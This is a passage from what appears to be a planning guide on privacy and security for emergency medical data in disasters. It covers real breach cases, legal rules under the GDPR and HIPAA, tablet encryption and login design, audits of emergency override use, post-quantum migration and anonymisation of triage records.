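| FEMA's hotel contractor, found in 2019 | FEMA sent more than the contractor needed | 2.5 million | None listed | No evidence of misuse |
| San Francisco police drones, found in 2026 | Open web link | Dozens of clear faces in 20 flights, plus six pilots | No medical records | Nobody knows who watched |
| FEMA, 2025 | Stolen login | FEMA and border agency staff, number not reported | None reported | Theft of staff data |
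| Red Cross tracing records, 2022 | Hacked servers at a contractor | More than 515,000 | None listed | Tracing service went offline |
| ESO Solutions, 2023 | Extortion gang | Nearly 3 million | Injuries and treatment | Theft of patient data |
| Bell Ambulance, 2025 | Extortion gang | 237,830 | Medical information | Gang published alleged files |

#### Oversharing with a contractor

FEMA pays for hotel rooms for disaster survivors who can't go home, through a program run by a contractor. The program used to reimburse survivors for their hotel bills, so the contractor needed their home addresses and bank details. FEMA has not reimbursed survivors this way since 2008, but it kept sending the contractor the same information for about ten years, until government auditors noticed. FEMA's *Survivor Privacy Incident* (2019) reports that this affected 2.5 million people, including about 1.8 million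 whose bank details FEMA sent.

FEMA deleted the data from the contractor's system, found no evidence that anyone had compromised it there, and offered survivors 18 months of credit monitoring. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA and Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (2025), the oversharing broke the Privacy Act, which limits what federal agencies may do with personal records. Encryption would not have prevented the oversharing, because the contractor was an authorised recipient and could have read everything.

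#### A link without a password

San Francisco's police use drones from the American company Skydio, whose software can create web links to live video. Officers responding to a call use these links to see the scene before they arrive. Skydio's chief executive, Bry, explains in *No data breach but plenty we can do better* that the links usually expire after 24 hours and can require a PIN. Somebody set one of these links to last a year with no PIN.

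DroneXL (2026) reports that two security researchers found the link in a public collection of web addresses in June. It dated from December 2025, so it had been open for roughly six months, about 180 times the usual period. It gave access to colour and thermal video from five drones, their positions, and the names and email addresses of six pilots. On one flight, a drone filmed officers through the windows of a high-rise flat during a well-being check, a visit to someone who may be ill or in danger. A neighbour who recognised the flat would have learned something about that person's health without seeing any medical record.

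The police said outsiders had "improperly obtained" the link. The researchers say they bypassed no security, and Bry accepts that his product made such links much too easy to create. He also admits that customers couldn't see who was watching, so the police can't establish whether anyone else watched before the researchers did.

#### Stolen login details

On 22 June 2025, an attacker used stolen login details to enter FEMA's network through Citrix software that lets staff open their work desktops remotely, according to Nextgov/FCW's *‘Widespread’ breach let hackers steal employee data from FEMA and CBP*, which draws on an internal presentation. The attacker copied data about employees of FEMA and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) from servers covering five states, including Texas and Louisiana. Investigators suspect the attacker exploited a Citrix flaw that can leak fragments of a device's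 memory. An attacker can use those fragments to piece together a working login and get past a second login check.

On 29 August, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, announced that it was dismissing FEMA technology staff over security failures. It said FEMA had fixed the flaw before anyone could take sensitive data. But on 10 September, according to the presentation, DHS and FEMA's technology office confirmed that someone had taken data. DHS accused the staff of resisting repairs and leaving the agency without multi-factor authentication, while internal meeting notes cite staff shortages and poor warnings from Citrix. Bloomberg's *FEMA, Customs and Border Protection Staff Data Stolen in Breach* (2025) reports that the attacker had access for several months.

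#### An attack on a contractor's servers

The first account of the attack from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was also incomplete. In January 2022, the ICRC described an attack on a company in Switzerland that it paid to store data. A month later, its director-general, Mardini, wrote in *ICRC cyber-attack* of an attack on the ICRC's own servers. Both descriptions can be right, because the ICRC maintained the data and applications on those servers, as The NonProfit Times' *Cyberattack On ICRC Compromises Data on 515,000 Clients* reports. An agency that rents space for its servers may still have to secure the software on them.

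The records came from Restoring Family Links, a service that reconnects relatives separated by war, migration and disaster. They included names, locations and contact details, and covered missing persons and detainees, according to the American Red Cross. In January, the ICRC had seen no sign that anyone had published the data. The clearest harm was to the service. The British Red Cross's *Statement on International Committee of the Red Cross cyber attack* (2022) reports that it was still offline on 25 February, weeks after families lost access to it.

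#### Ambulance records

ESO Solutions, which sells software to ambulance services and hospitals, detected and stopped a ransomware attack on 28 September 2023. In such attacks, criminals lock a company's data and demand money to unlock it. On 23 October, ESO determined that the attackers had reached the health information of patients, most of whom had probably never heard of the company. The attackers had copied the information before they tried to lock anything, according to The Record's *Nearly 3 million affected by ransomware attack on medical software firm*. The files varied from person to person, but the legal news site JD Supra lists Social Security numbers, dates of birth, and types and dates of injury and treatment.

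An ambulance operator can lose the same kind of data directly. The Record's *235,000 affected by cyberattack on largest ambulance provider in Wisconsin* (2026) reports that Bell Ambulance noticed an intruder on 13 February 2025. According to Security Affairs' *Bell Ambulance data breach impacted over 238,000 people* (2026), the Medusa gang said it had taken more than 219 gigabytes and published what it claimed were the files. Bell disclosed the breach in April 2025 but did not finish identifying the people affected until February 2026. Its filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) shows that its letters to patients were dated 9 March 2026, almost 13 months after it noticed the intruder.

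Only the two ambulance cases clearly involved medical records. The 2025 attack on the CodeRED alert system, for instance, exposed contact details and passwords. The ambulance cases also point to a limit in the county's plan. Its cheapest control against an extortion gang, an offline copy of the records, would let medics keep working but would do nothing about the copy the gang had stolen. Six well-known cases aren't enough to tell which cause is the most common. But a first announcement that no sensitive data was taken is weak evidence, because the ESO and FEMA investigations both took weeks to find the theft.

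### Who is hurt by a leak

Credit monitoring can warn a survivor that someone is borrowing money in her name. This helps against fraud, which does happen after disasters. In 2017, FEMA found aid applications that people had filed with somebody else's details, though it does not link them to the hotel contractor. Credit monitoring does nothing about the other ways a leak can hurt people.

A woman who has left a violent partner may be in danger if he learns which evacuation centre she is in. He could find out from a name on a shelter list or a recognisable face in a drone video, without seeing her medical record. Refugees and former detainees may have similar reasons to fear a government or an armed group. For many of the people in the ICRC's files, whom Mardini described as "among the world's least powerful", disclosing a location was probably more dangerous than disclosing a broken arm, so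 the county shouldn't reserve its strictest rules for data that looks medical.

Other patients have conditions that people may hold against them, such as HIV, addiction or a mental illness. A medic needs to know about an HIV drug because it can interact with other medicines, but the person counting ambulances at the command post doesn't. A leaked diagnosis can't be changed the way a bank account number can. Patients who expect a leak may also not mention a drug they take, which makes their treatment less safe.

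Families can learn of a death online before anyone rings them. A neighbour might post a video frame of a covered body outside a house the family recognises, or a photograph of a tablet showing a name beside the category for the dead. Live links add to this risk because viewers see the scene while police are still trying to find the next of kin.

There is no publicly documented case of violence resulting from any of the six leaks. That is only slightly reassuring, because a woman whose former partner appears at her shelter can't tell whether he used a list, or which one.

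### Five decisions to make before collecting anything

The county can take each kind of data through the same five decisions, on paper, before the season starts.

Planners first write down the data's purpose, meaning which decision it will inform and who makes that decision. If nobody can name a decision, the county doesn't collect the data. A purpose can also end. FEMA kept sending bank details after its reason for doing so expired in 2008, and a yearly check of every field in each automatic transfer would probably have caught the mistake. Survivors can't be expected to catch such mistakes, because they have little choice about what they hand over. The Congressional Research Service notes that FEMA may delay or refuse aid to people who withhold required information.

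The second decision is how little data will serve the purpose. Hospitals need names and allergies, while the command post needs to know how many urgent patients are waiting and where. Cameras can collect less too. San Francisco's written policy told drone pilots to avoid filming people who had nothing to do with a mission, yet its drones recorded the leaked flights from takeoff to landing. DroneXL contrasts this with Montgomery County, which points its drones' cameras at the horizon on the way to a call. A default camera angle works even when a tired pilot forgets the policy. Collecting too little is dangerous, however. If a triage record holds only a wristband number and two wristbands get swapped, nobody may notice before a transfusion, so the record needs a second identifier such as a date of birth.

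The third decision is whether the device can do the processing. A robot that calculates a pulse on board can send the medic two numbers instead of the face video, and the calculation still works when the network is down. But once the robot has deleted the video, nobody can check a strange reading against it. A sensible compromise is to hold the clip in the robot's temporary memory until a medic has examined the patient, then erase it. Buyers should test that the robot does this, because if it also saves the clip to a memory card, anyone who finds the robot could get the video.

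The fourth is a deletion date, which has to cover every copy, including the offline backup. In the county's flood, a drone photograph is stored in seven places and a patient's record in three. Ambulance services usually have to keep medical records for years, so the service keeps one official copy and deletes the others. A rough measure of exposure is the number of records multiplied by the total days their copies exist. If all three copies of 300 records last a year, that is 300 × 3 × 365, or 328,500 record-days. Clearing the tablets after one day and the field server after seven cuts it to 300 × (1 + 7 + 365), or 111,900, about a third as many.

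Deletion can also destroy evidence that the public has a right to, such as footage relevant to a complaint about police treatment. The county should suspend deletion of footage related to a complaint or investigation. For other flights, it can publish a log without the video, as San Francisco already does. European services will also have to keep logs of high-risk AI tools, so those logs should refer to patients by number.

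The fifth is the contractor's terms. The contract should list the fields the contractor receives and forbid any other use, including training AI models on patients' images, unless the county agrees in writing. It should also bind subcontractors, set a date for returning or deleting the data, and require proof that this was done. Bell's patients waited about a year for their letters, so the county should ask for a first warning within a day or two of any suspected breach, even if the contractor doesn't yet know whose data is involved. These terms can't prevent a theft, but they limit how much data can be stolen and how long patients go without knowing.

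The table shows what the invented county decides.

| Data | Purpose | What it keeps | When it deletes the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage record | Treating the patient and handing over to the hospital | Two identifiers, category, injuries, allergies, treatment | Tablet after a day, field server after seven |
| Call recording | Sending help, reviewing the call later | The recording | Automatic transcript after 30 days |
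| Colour and thermal video | Finding people | Clips that show someone in need of help | Live video at once, clips after seven days |
| Remote pulse and breathing | Choosing whom a medic sees first | Two numbers and the time | Face video once a medic has seen the patient |
| Casualty locations | Guiding crews | Pins without names | When the rescue ends |

The county also sets every video link to require a passcode and expire at the end of the shift. The remaining data will often still identify people, so the county needs, as a separate step, to remove identities from anything it wants to share for research.

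### What the law allows in an emergency

European and American law both allow responders to use health data to save an unconscious patient. They differ mainly in who has to follow the rules.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly every organisation in a response, including fire services, charities and drone companies, though police investigating crimes follow a separate directive. It bans the use of health data unless a listed exception applies. One exception allows its use to protect somebody's vital interests when the patient is physically or legally unable to consent, so a medic may record an unconscious man's injuries. For patients who can talk, health services usually rely on another exception, for medical care by people with a duty of confidentiality.

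Organisations that rely on the exceptions must still collect only the data they need, keep it no longer than necessary and secure it. A contractor may use the data only on the organisation's instructions and must delete or return it when the work ends. Organisations must also assess the risks in writing before using health data on a large scale, which is hard to do during a disaster. The GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, although individual countries can, so a European service needs its own rule about when it may release a dead person's name.

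The main health privacy law in the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), lets medical staff share whatever another provider needs for treatment without the patient's permission, whether or not there is a disaster. Staff may also tell relatives, or a relief organisation such as the Red Cross, where a patient is, their general condition, or that they have died. They should ask the patient first if they can, unless asking would interfere with the emergency response. They can also share information to prevent a serious and imminent threat. These rules do not let a hospital give a patient's record to a journalist.

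HIPAA still applies during a disaster, but the health secretary may waive penalties for a few specific duties, such as giving out privacy notices. The secretary can do this only when the president has declared a disaster or emergency and the secretary has declared a public health emergency. The waiver covers only hospitals in the emergency area that have activated their disaster plans, and lasts up to 72 hours from activation. The duty to secure electronic records continues throughout.

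The larger gap is that HIPAA protects health information only when certain organisations hold it. These are health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, healthcare providers that bill electronically, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. In the county's flood, HIPAA would cover the ambulance service's record of the man with the head injury if the service bills insurers electronically. It probably wouldn't cover the fire department's drone video of the same man, unless the department also runs an ambulance service that bills this way and treats the drones as part of that service. HIPAA generally doesn't cover police, shelter volunteers or most emergency call centres either. State privacy laws may apply to them, but these vary.

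The Privacy Act covers FEMA's records and protects citizens and permanent residents. The Congressional Research Service explains that sharing other people's data depends on the agency's own privacy assessments. A foreign worker who fills in an aid form may therefore have less legal protection than a citizen who fills in the same one. In 2025, members of Congress raised concerns about the Department of Government Efficiency getting access to survivors' information.

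The county can close much of the gap itself by writing one set of rules for health data and requiring every team to sign it before receiving an account, whether or not HIPAA applies to that team. The fire department's drone video of the man with the head injury would then have a stated purpose, a deletion date and a limit on who can see it, as his ambulance record does.

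## Encrypting patient records and controlling who can open them

Once the county has decided what a triage record contains, it has to make sure that medics, ambulance crews and hospitals can read the record and that no one else can. Encryption doesn't protect a tablet that someone has already unlocked, so controlling who can log in matters as much as the strength of the encryption.

### One record from the street to its deletion

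The medic scans the wristband of the man with the head injury and enters his details. She has no network connection, so the tablet creates the record locally. While she types, the text is unencrypted on the screen and in the tablet's working memory, so anyone looking over her shoulder can read it and malware that streams the screen can capture it. Encryption also doesn't catch mistakes, so if she enters the wrong blood type, the error carries through every later step.

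When a responder saves a patient record, the tablet encrypts it, usually with AES, a cipher that uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. In a well-designed app, each record has its own key, and a master key encrypts all of those keys. A security chip in the tablet releases the master key only after a successful login, so someone who removes the memory can't read the records. PIN guesses also have to go through the chip, which can stop responding after a few wrong tries.

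The tablet keeps the master key in its memory while the medic works. Some apps leave it there after the screen locks, so the county should ask the supplier whether locking the screen also removes the key from memory. Messages may also appear on a locked screen, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finds security issues with first responder mobile wearable devices*, an article on work by the US standards agency NIST. The triage app should therefore keep patients' names out of its notifications.

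When the ambulance arrives, the tablet sends the record to the field server over Wi-Fi, and the crew's own tablet fetches it from there. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption used by secure websites, protects the record during both transfers. The server proves its identity with a certificate, so a stranger's laptop impersonating the server should fail the check. But the server decrypts what it receives, and its administrator can read every record on it.

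The app can encrypt the record's key twice, once for the ambulance service and once for the hospital, so that both can open the record while the field server only stores it. If the ambulance diverts to another hospital, staff there won't have a key to open the record. The county records service should therefore also hold a copy of the key, although that gives intruders another place to steal it from.

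If the Wi-Fi is down, the record has to travel with the patient. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a design proposal from 2026, describes a plastic card with a printed code and a wireless chip. Anyone opening the basic information needs both the card and a PIN, and the issuer can cancel a lost card remotely. A cancellation can't reach a card reader that is offline, so a flood that cuts the network would weaken this safeguard. A paper tag also keeps the record with the patient and costs less, but nothing protects the information if the tag falls off.

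The record goes from the field server by satellite to the county records service and then to the hospital, again over TLS. The service decrypts records for any account with permission to see them, so encryption does little to stop someone with a stolen login, such as the intruder who got into FEMA's network in 2025.

Overwriting a file is an unreliable way to delete a patient record from a tablet, because the tablet's memory writes new data in a new location and may leave the old data for some time. The app should destroy the record's encryption key instead, which makes any leftover fragments unreadable. Destroying the key doesn't affect screenshots, printouts or the hospital's own copy. It also fails if a backup still holds the key, so the county should test this by trying to restore a deleted record from its backup.

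### Logging in with wet gloves

Choong, Franklin and Greene (2016), in *Usability and Security Considerations for Public Safety Mobile Authentication*, rated 17 ways of logging in on a smartphone in the field. They judged passwords, PINs, fingerprints and a badge combined with a PIN impractical for ambulance staff, mainly because of gloves. They called face recognition "challenging". They considered it feasible to use small wireless devices worn by the medic or keys built into the phone. The ratings come from discussions with six experts and from earlier research, and the researchers say responders still need to test them.

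| Method | With gloves | Without a network | With unfamiliar staff | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Very hard to type | Works if the tablet can check it | Someone has to create and hand out each one | Staff share it |
| PIN with a badge | Badge works, PIN doesn't | Works if the tablet can check the badge | Spare badges and PINs | Badge stays with the tablet |
| Hardware key worn on the wrist | Works | Works if the tablet can check the key | Spare keys | A thief takes the key too |
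| Fingerprint or face | Gloves block one, masks the other | Works | Each person registers on each tablet | Rejects the right person |
| Buddy approval | Works with the colleague's badge | Works | Needs one colleague whom the system knows | A tired colleague approves anyone |

A hardware key is a small device that holds a secret and never reveals it. The tablet sends the key a random number, the key signs it with that secret, and the tablet checks the signature. Someone who records the exchange can't use it to log in later, because each login uses a different number. A key built into the tablet works the same way but identifies the tablet, so by itself it doesn't show which of thirty medics is using the tablet.

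Fingerprint and face unlock are also harder to set up when staff share tablets. NIST's *Using Mobile Device Biometrics for Authenticating First Responders*, a 2021 draft, explains that each person has to register on each device because a central system can't send the prints to it. Thirty medics sharing twelve tablets would need 360 registrations, or six hours at a minute each. Android devices at the time usually supported only three ordinary users with separate profiles. Several medics can register their fingerprints under one profile, but then the app can't tell which of them unlocked the tablet, the same problem as with the shared "triage1" login.

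According to the same draft, Google allowed fingerprint and face unlocking on Android to reject the right person up to 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, 90 of the county's 900 record openings would need a second attempt or a PIN, even with clean, bare hands. NIST advises agencies to set up a backup such as a PIN, so a tablet with a fingerprint reader can also be opened with a PIN.

In buddy approval, a medic already registered in the system vouches for a newcomer by tapping her own badge. This helps when several agencies arrive at once, but an attacker with one stolen badge could use it to admit others. The approval should expire after a few hours, the system should log both names, and the newcomer shouldn't be able to approve anyone else.

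### What staff do when logins are slow

Few timings exist from ambulances and disaster sites, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals and pharmacies. *Mobile Electronic Medical Records Promote Workflow* tracked doctors using records on mobile devices, and 10 of the 62 logins it recorded failed (16 per cent). With so few logins, the true rate could be between about 9 and 27 per cent. If 16 per cent of the county's 900 logins failed once, retyping passwords at 40 seconds each would take about 97 minutes in total, compared with 12 minutes for tapping badges again at five seconds each.

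The doctors also let 49 of 52 sessions time out instead of logging out. A county should assume its medics will put tablets down unlocked, and it should choose a login that accounts for this.

Health workers describe several ways around slow logins. One respondent in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives*, an Australian survey, needed 15 minutes to log in to every system. *Qualitative study exploring the phenomenon of multiple electronic prescribing systems* quotes a hospital worker with about seven passwords who stored them in a phone and had started making them all the same. In English pharmacies, each person had their own smartcard, but *Meeting user needs in national healthcare systems* found that whoever arrived first often left their card in the reader all day, and everyone else worked under that person's name.

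Most of those interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* denied sharing logins, but five members of the hospital's support team said that it happened. The reasons were a lack of time or no computer within reach. Interviews probably understate the practice, so a county would learn more by looking for accounts in use on two tablets at once.

In *Designing privacy-friendly digital whiteboards for mediation of clinical progress*, hospital staff found swiping a badge and entering a PIN quick and simple, but some said that having to insert the card would be less convenient. A card in a slot is also easy to leave behind.

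Choong and colleagues suggest that responders log in once per shift and that the agency remotely lock or wipe lost devices. In a flood, the invented county can have each medic log in at the start of her shift, in a dry tent with her gloves off, using a wireless wristband and a six-digit PIN. The tablet allows ten guesses, so a thief with both the wristband and the tablet has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing a random PIN. For the rest of the shift, the wristband alone unlocks any tablet within arm's reach, and the tablet locks when she walks away, with or without a network.

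The system is vulnerable if a thief takes both the tablet and the wristband during a shift, or if a medic hangs the wristband on the tablet's handle. The county keeps spare wristbands in a sealed box for visiting medics. It signs each one digitally, as it might sign a robot's certificate, so that a tablet can recognise it without a network. Each wristband stops working at the end of the shift.

### Emergency override, step by step

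Suppose the man with the head injury is unconscious, and the hospital's record of his medicines is one that he has restricted. Emergency override lets the medic open it anyway. Australia's national system, My Health Record, is a useful model because its operator logs every override. Patients there can set an access code, which clinicians can bypass in an emergency. The county could use these steps:

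1. The medic has to be treating the patient and logged in under her own name. Volunteers, dispatchers and shared accounts don't get the button.
2. The tablet asks for a reason. Australian law allows an override to reduce a serious threat to someone when getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable, or to reduce a serious threat to public health or safety. Large buttons such as "unconscious" let a gloved medic answer with one tap.
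3. The record opens at once, for this patient only, and closes again after an hour.
4. The system logs her name, the time, the patient and what she opened. Without a network, the tablet saves the entry where she can't delete it and sends it later. ANMJ's *The break glass function in My Health Record*, written for nurses, advises them also to note why they couldn't get consent.
5. The system alerts the county's privacy officer. Australian patients can also choose to get a text or email each time someone overrides their settings.
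6. Within a week, a reviewer from outside the team compares each entry with the list of patients the medic treated, and asks her about any that don't fit.

#### How often staff use it, and how often they misuse it

The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* found that clinicians' monthly use of the override, which opens records that patients have restricted, rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, about 0.1 per cent of all uses of the system. Patients had set restrictions in only 8.2 per cent of these cases, which suggests that clinicians misunderstood the override more often than they abused it. The agency running the system asked for an explanation each time but didn't always get one. Some explanations indicated possible breaches of the law, but by the time of the audit the agency had reported none of them to the privacy regulator.

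By 2022 the annual number of emergency overrides had reached 6,557. The regulator then surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that had used the override that year, according to the central log. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* reports that, of the 222 that said how often they had used it, 145 (65 per cent) said never and only 37 gave the right number. Fewer than 13 per cent reviewed their system's access logs, and almost half of the organisations with a written rule about recording overrides didn't keep the records.

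About 5 per cent of respondents gave only reasons that the law doesn't allow. The true share is probably higher, because organisations that don't know they used the override can't say why they did. Another 65 respondents said the patient had agreed, which may be lawful but isn't what the override is for. Sixteen had found possible misuse, which the law required them to report to both the regulator and the system's operator. Six said they had told the operator, and five said they had told the regulator. The OAIC's examples of prohibited use include looking up a relative and checking a job applicant's vaccinations.

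Hospitals can see far more overrides than this. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital records system and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study, possibly the same one, in which about 45 per cent of users had authorised their own access, opening the records of about half of 100,000 patients.

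The gap between 0.1 per cent and half probably has more to do with the ordinary permissions than with the staff. If the normal rules are too narrow for the work, people override them all day, and a snooper is hard to spot among the staff who do. Reviewing the overrides also becomes impractical. If each one takes five minutes to check, overrides for 2 per cent of the county's 300 patients take half an hour, while overrides for half of them take 12 and a half hours.

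The county should let every medic on shift open every triage record at the scene without an override, and keep the override for older hospital records and entries that a patient has restricted. If medics need the override for more than a few per cent of patients, the county should widen the ordinary permissions.

### The objection that access control costs lives

Some evidence supports this objection. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, several emergency departments required a pharmacist to authorise certain drugs, and the resulting delays harmed patients. A login that fails during urgent care could cause similar harm.

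The departments responded by adding an emergency override and keeping the pharmacist's check for cases that could wait. This is a good argument for building a quick override into controls, but the cases concern drug approval rather than access to records. The review doesn't report how many patients were harmed or whether the harm stopped after the change.

Weak access control can also lead to injuries. A support worker interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* described how someone with too little knowledge who was using a doctor's login could order a drug the patient is allergic to. On a shared tablet, a medic may mistakenly add notes to a record that the last user left open.

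An override only partly answers the objection. Fewer than half of the organisations in the OAIC survey trained their staff to use one, and a medic who has never used it may not find it in the middle of the night. If the hospital's system is unreachable, the override can open only records already stored on the tablet.

Medics should therefore be able to read, without logging in, the facts that change treatment in the first minutes. The county can print drug allergies on the patient's tag, where anyone close enough to treat him can read them. For an HIV drug, which the patient may want to hide, the county can instead print a note to check the record before giving medicines. Similarly, responders use voice radios without logging in, and Choong and colleagues argue that calls on newer devices should work the same way.

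The county can settle much of the argument over access controls by timing a medic in wet gloves as they pick up a locked tablet, with the network off, and find a patient's allergies. If this takes longer than 15 seconds (an illustrative limit), the county should loosen the control or change the equipment before the season starts.

### One lost tablet in the flood

By evening the county has 300 patients. If every tablet keeps every record so that any medic can treat anyone, one lost and unlocked tablet exposes all 300. If each tablet instead deletes a record once the field server has a copy, the same loss exposes only the patients whose records haven't synchronised. For a medic working out of Wi-Fi range, that might be 25 patients.

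Those 25 records are also the only ones with no other copy. If they are lost, somebody has to triage 25 people again, which takes about two hours at five minutes each. Tablets could work in pairs and copy unsynchronised records to each other over a short-range link. If the partner also has 25 waiting, losing one tablet then exposes 50 patients' records, but the treatment records survive on the other tablet.

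| Rule | Patients exposed if the lost tablet is unlocked | Records lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every record | 300 | 25 |
| Delete synchronised records | 25 | 25 |
| Delete synchronised records, and work in pairs | 50 | 0 |

If the tablet is locked and the app has removed the master key, whoever finds it probably can't read any patient records under any of the three rules. If one lost tablet in five is unlocked (an invented share), each lost tablet exposes, on average, the records of 60 patients under the first rule and five under the second.

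A tablet that deletes a record as soon as it has sent it will lose the record if the connection drops halfway. It should wait until the server has saved the record and returned its SHA-256 hash, and delete only if that hash matches its own. The server could also be lost, because it is in a vehicle beside a flooded river. If the satellite link fails for three hours while 20 patients an hour arrive, 60 records will exist only in that vehicle. If tablets instead waited for the county records service to confirm its copy, each would hold about five more records. The lost tablet would then expose about 30 patients instead of 25, which is worth accepting to avoid losing 60 records with the vehicle.

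The tablet should also keep a record until the medic has handed the patient over, or she may be unable to check an allergy when the Wi-Fi drops. The county's rule that tablets clear their records after a day needs an exception for records not yet synchronised, and the tablet should warn the medic about them.

These figures hold only if the finder can't use the tablet to fetch more records. NIST points out that an unlocked device may still be logged in to the server, in which case the finder could download the other 275 records. Biometric Update reports that NIST rated the loss of an ambulance crew's device as only a moderate threat to confidentiality, partly because patient databases often require another login. That reasoning doesn't apply to a tablet that stores records for offline use and stays logged in all shift.

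When a tablet goes missing, the medic should report it at once, and the county should make clear that nobody will get into trouble for reporting it. The technician then cancels the tablet's certificate and its open sessions on the field server and the county records service so that it can't fetch anything else. She sends the wipe command last, because the tablet may hold the only copy of some records and somebody may find it within minutes.

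The tablet may be offline and never receive the command, so the app should also remove its master key after 12 hours without contact with the field server. The encrypted records stay on the tablet, and the county can open them with a recovery key if the tablet is found. The timer should depend on the field server, not the internet, because a long internet outage would otherwise lock all twelve tablets at once.

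### Records that must stay secret for decades

Encryption for patient records has to last much longer than a drone's command key, which only has to resist attack until the county replaces it. A diagnosis recorded for a child in this flood could still harm her in 2080, and anyone who copies the encrypted record now has until then to break the encryption.

AES protects the record, but two devices first have to agree on a key over a link that others can intercept. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and the other common methods. It would weaken AES much less, and 256-bit AES keys leave a wide security margin. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that, according to the US National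 Security Agency (NSA), attackers are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

Recent findings from AI companies are another reason to hurry. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

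They haven't published their methods or named the weak algorithms. Since they urge a faster move to the new standards, which rest on different mathematics, the flaws are probably in today's public-key methods. Both companies now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

Two other findings from this year are easy to confuse with the ones in the statement. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new theoretical approach to the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run, but that outside experts consider the result far from a practical attack and advise organisations to keep switching to the new standards. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described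 a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. The attack doesn't affect AES as products use it.

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to list where they use encryption methods vulnerable to quantum computers, require post-quantum methods in purchases, and make sure that they can replace algorithms later. It warned that signature checks built into hardware may be impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A county can follow the same steps, although the advisory isn't addressed to counties. An executive order this year moved the US federal deadline for the switch from 2035 to 2030, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asks large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035.

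A simple sum shows why the wait matters. Some records will become readable too soon if:

years a record must stay secret + years until the county switches > years until someone breaks the old method

If a child's record must stay secret for 50 years and the county takes four years to switch encryption methods, the old methods would have to remain secure for 54 years, until 2080, to protect the last record sent under them. Switching later can't protect traffic that somebody has already recorded, so the county should also send the hospital only the data it needs.

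For the tablets, the county should ask its suppliers for AES with 256-bit keys in storage and TLS 1.3 with a hybrid key exchange on every link. A hybrid combines an older method with a newer one, and an attacker has to break both, so the older method still offers protection if ML-KEM proves weak. The county should also check how it protects the keys to its offline backup, because if it uses RSA, an attacker who breaks RSA can decrypt the backup however strong its cipher is.

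Much of this may arrive as software updates, and the rest can go into the next contract, but it shouldn't delay the wristbands. Someone who wants to read the flood's network traffic in 2050 has to record it now and later break the encryption, whereas anyone who reaches an unlocked tablet on a wall can read its records that same evening.

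## Anonymising data before sharing it

Encryption and logins keep strangers out of the county's records, but the county also has to decide what to send to people with good reasons to ask. A hospital treating one of the 300 flood patients needs that patient's whole record. A family-tracing service needs names and contact details, but rarely a diagnosis. Supply planners need to know how many people with broken bones are at each evacuation centre. Researchers studying which injuries floods cause need patterns across many patients, but not their identities.

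Researchers are the hardest case, because the details that make records useful to them also make patients recognisable.

### Why coded records still identify people

The usual first step is to replace each name with a code, such as "patient 117", and lock away the list that links codes to names. The records are then pseudonymised, and anyone with the list can still identify the patients. This helps if a researcher discovers a dangerous drug error and the county has to find the patient. Data are anonymised when nobody can reasonably identify anyone from them, so the county couldn't find that patient.

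The difference matters legally in Europe because the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) explains that the test for anonymity considers both current technology and how it may develop. European regulators have suggested checking whether an outsider can single out one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something new about the person. The county holds the list of codes, so it still has to treat the coded records as personal data.

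Hospitals sometimes use another kind of code, a scrambled token made from a patient's name, birth date and similar details, to match patients with another hospital's without exchanging names. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* measured how often patients could be re-identified when hospitals shared these tokens alongside supposedly de-identified details. For most types of token, the rate stayed below 1 per cent in populations of up to 5 million, though even half a per cent of 5 million is 25,000 people. The rate rose sharply as the population approached 25 million.

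### Eight patients from one village

These eight invented triage records come from one village. The county has already removed the names.

| Record | Age | Sex | Street | Injury | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | F | Mill Lane | Broken wrist | Asthma |
| 2 | 24 | M | Mill Lane | Cut foot | None |
| 3 | 37 | F | Church Road | Cut hand | Epilepsy |
| 4 | 45 | M | Quay Street | Broken ankle | None |
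| 5 | 62 | M | Church Road | Broken leg | Diabetes |
| 6 | 76 | F | Quay Street | Broken wrist | Dementia |
| 7 | 81 | F | Church Road | Cut leg | Dementia |
| 8 | 84 | M | Mill Lane | Broken arm | Dementia |

Each record has a different age, so anyone who knows a patient's age can find that patient's record. Sex and street alone are enough to identify records 1, 4, 5 and 6. A neighbour who saw a man from Church Road leave on a stretcher can find his record and learn that he has diabetes.

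A common remedy is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of recognisable details in the data to be shared by at least *k* people. The county picks *k* = 3 and assumes that outsiders might know a patient's age, sex, street and injury (a plaster cast, for example, is easy to see). It wants to protect the last column.

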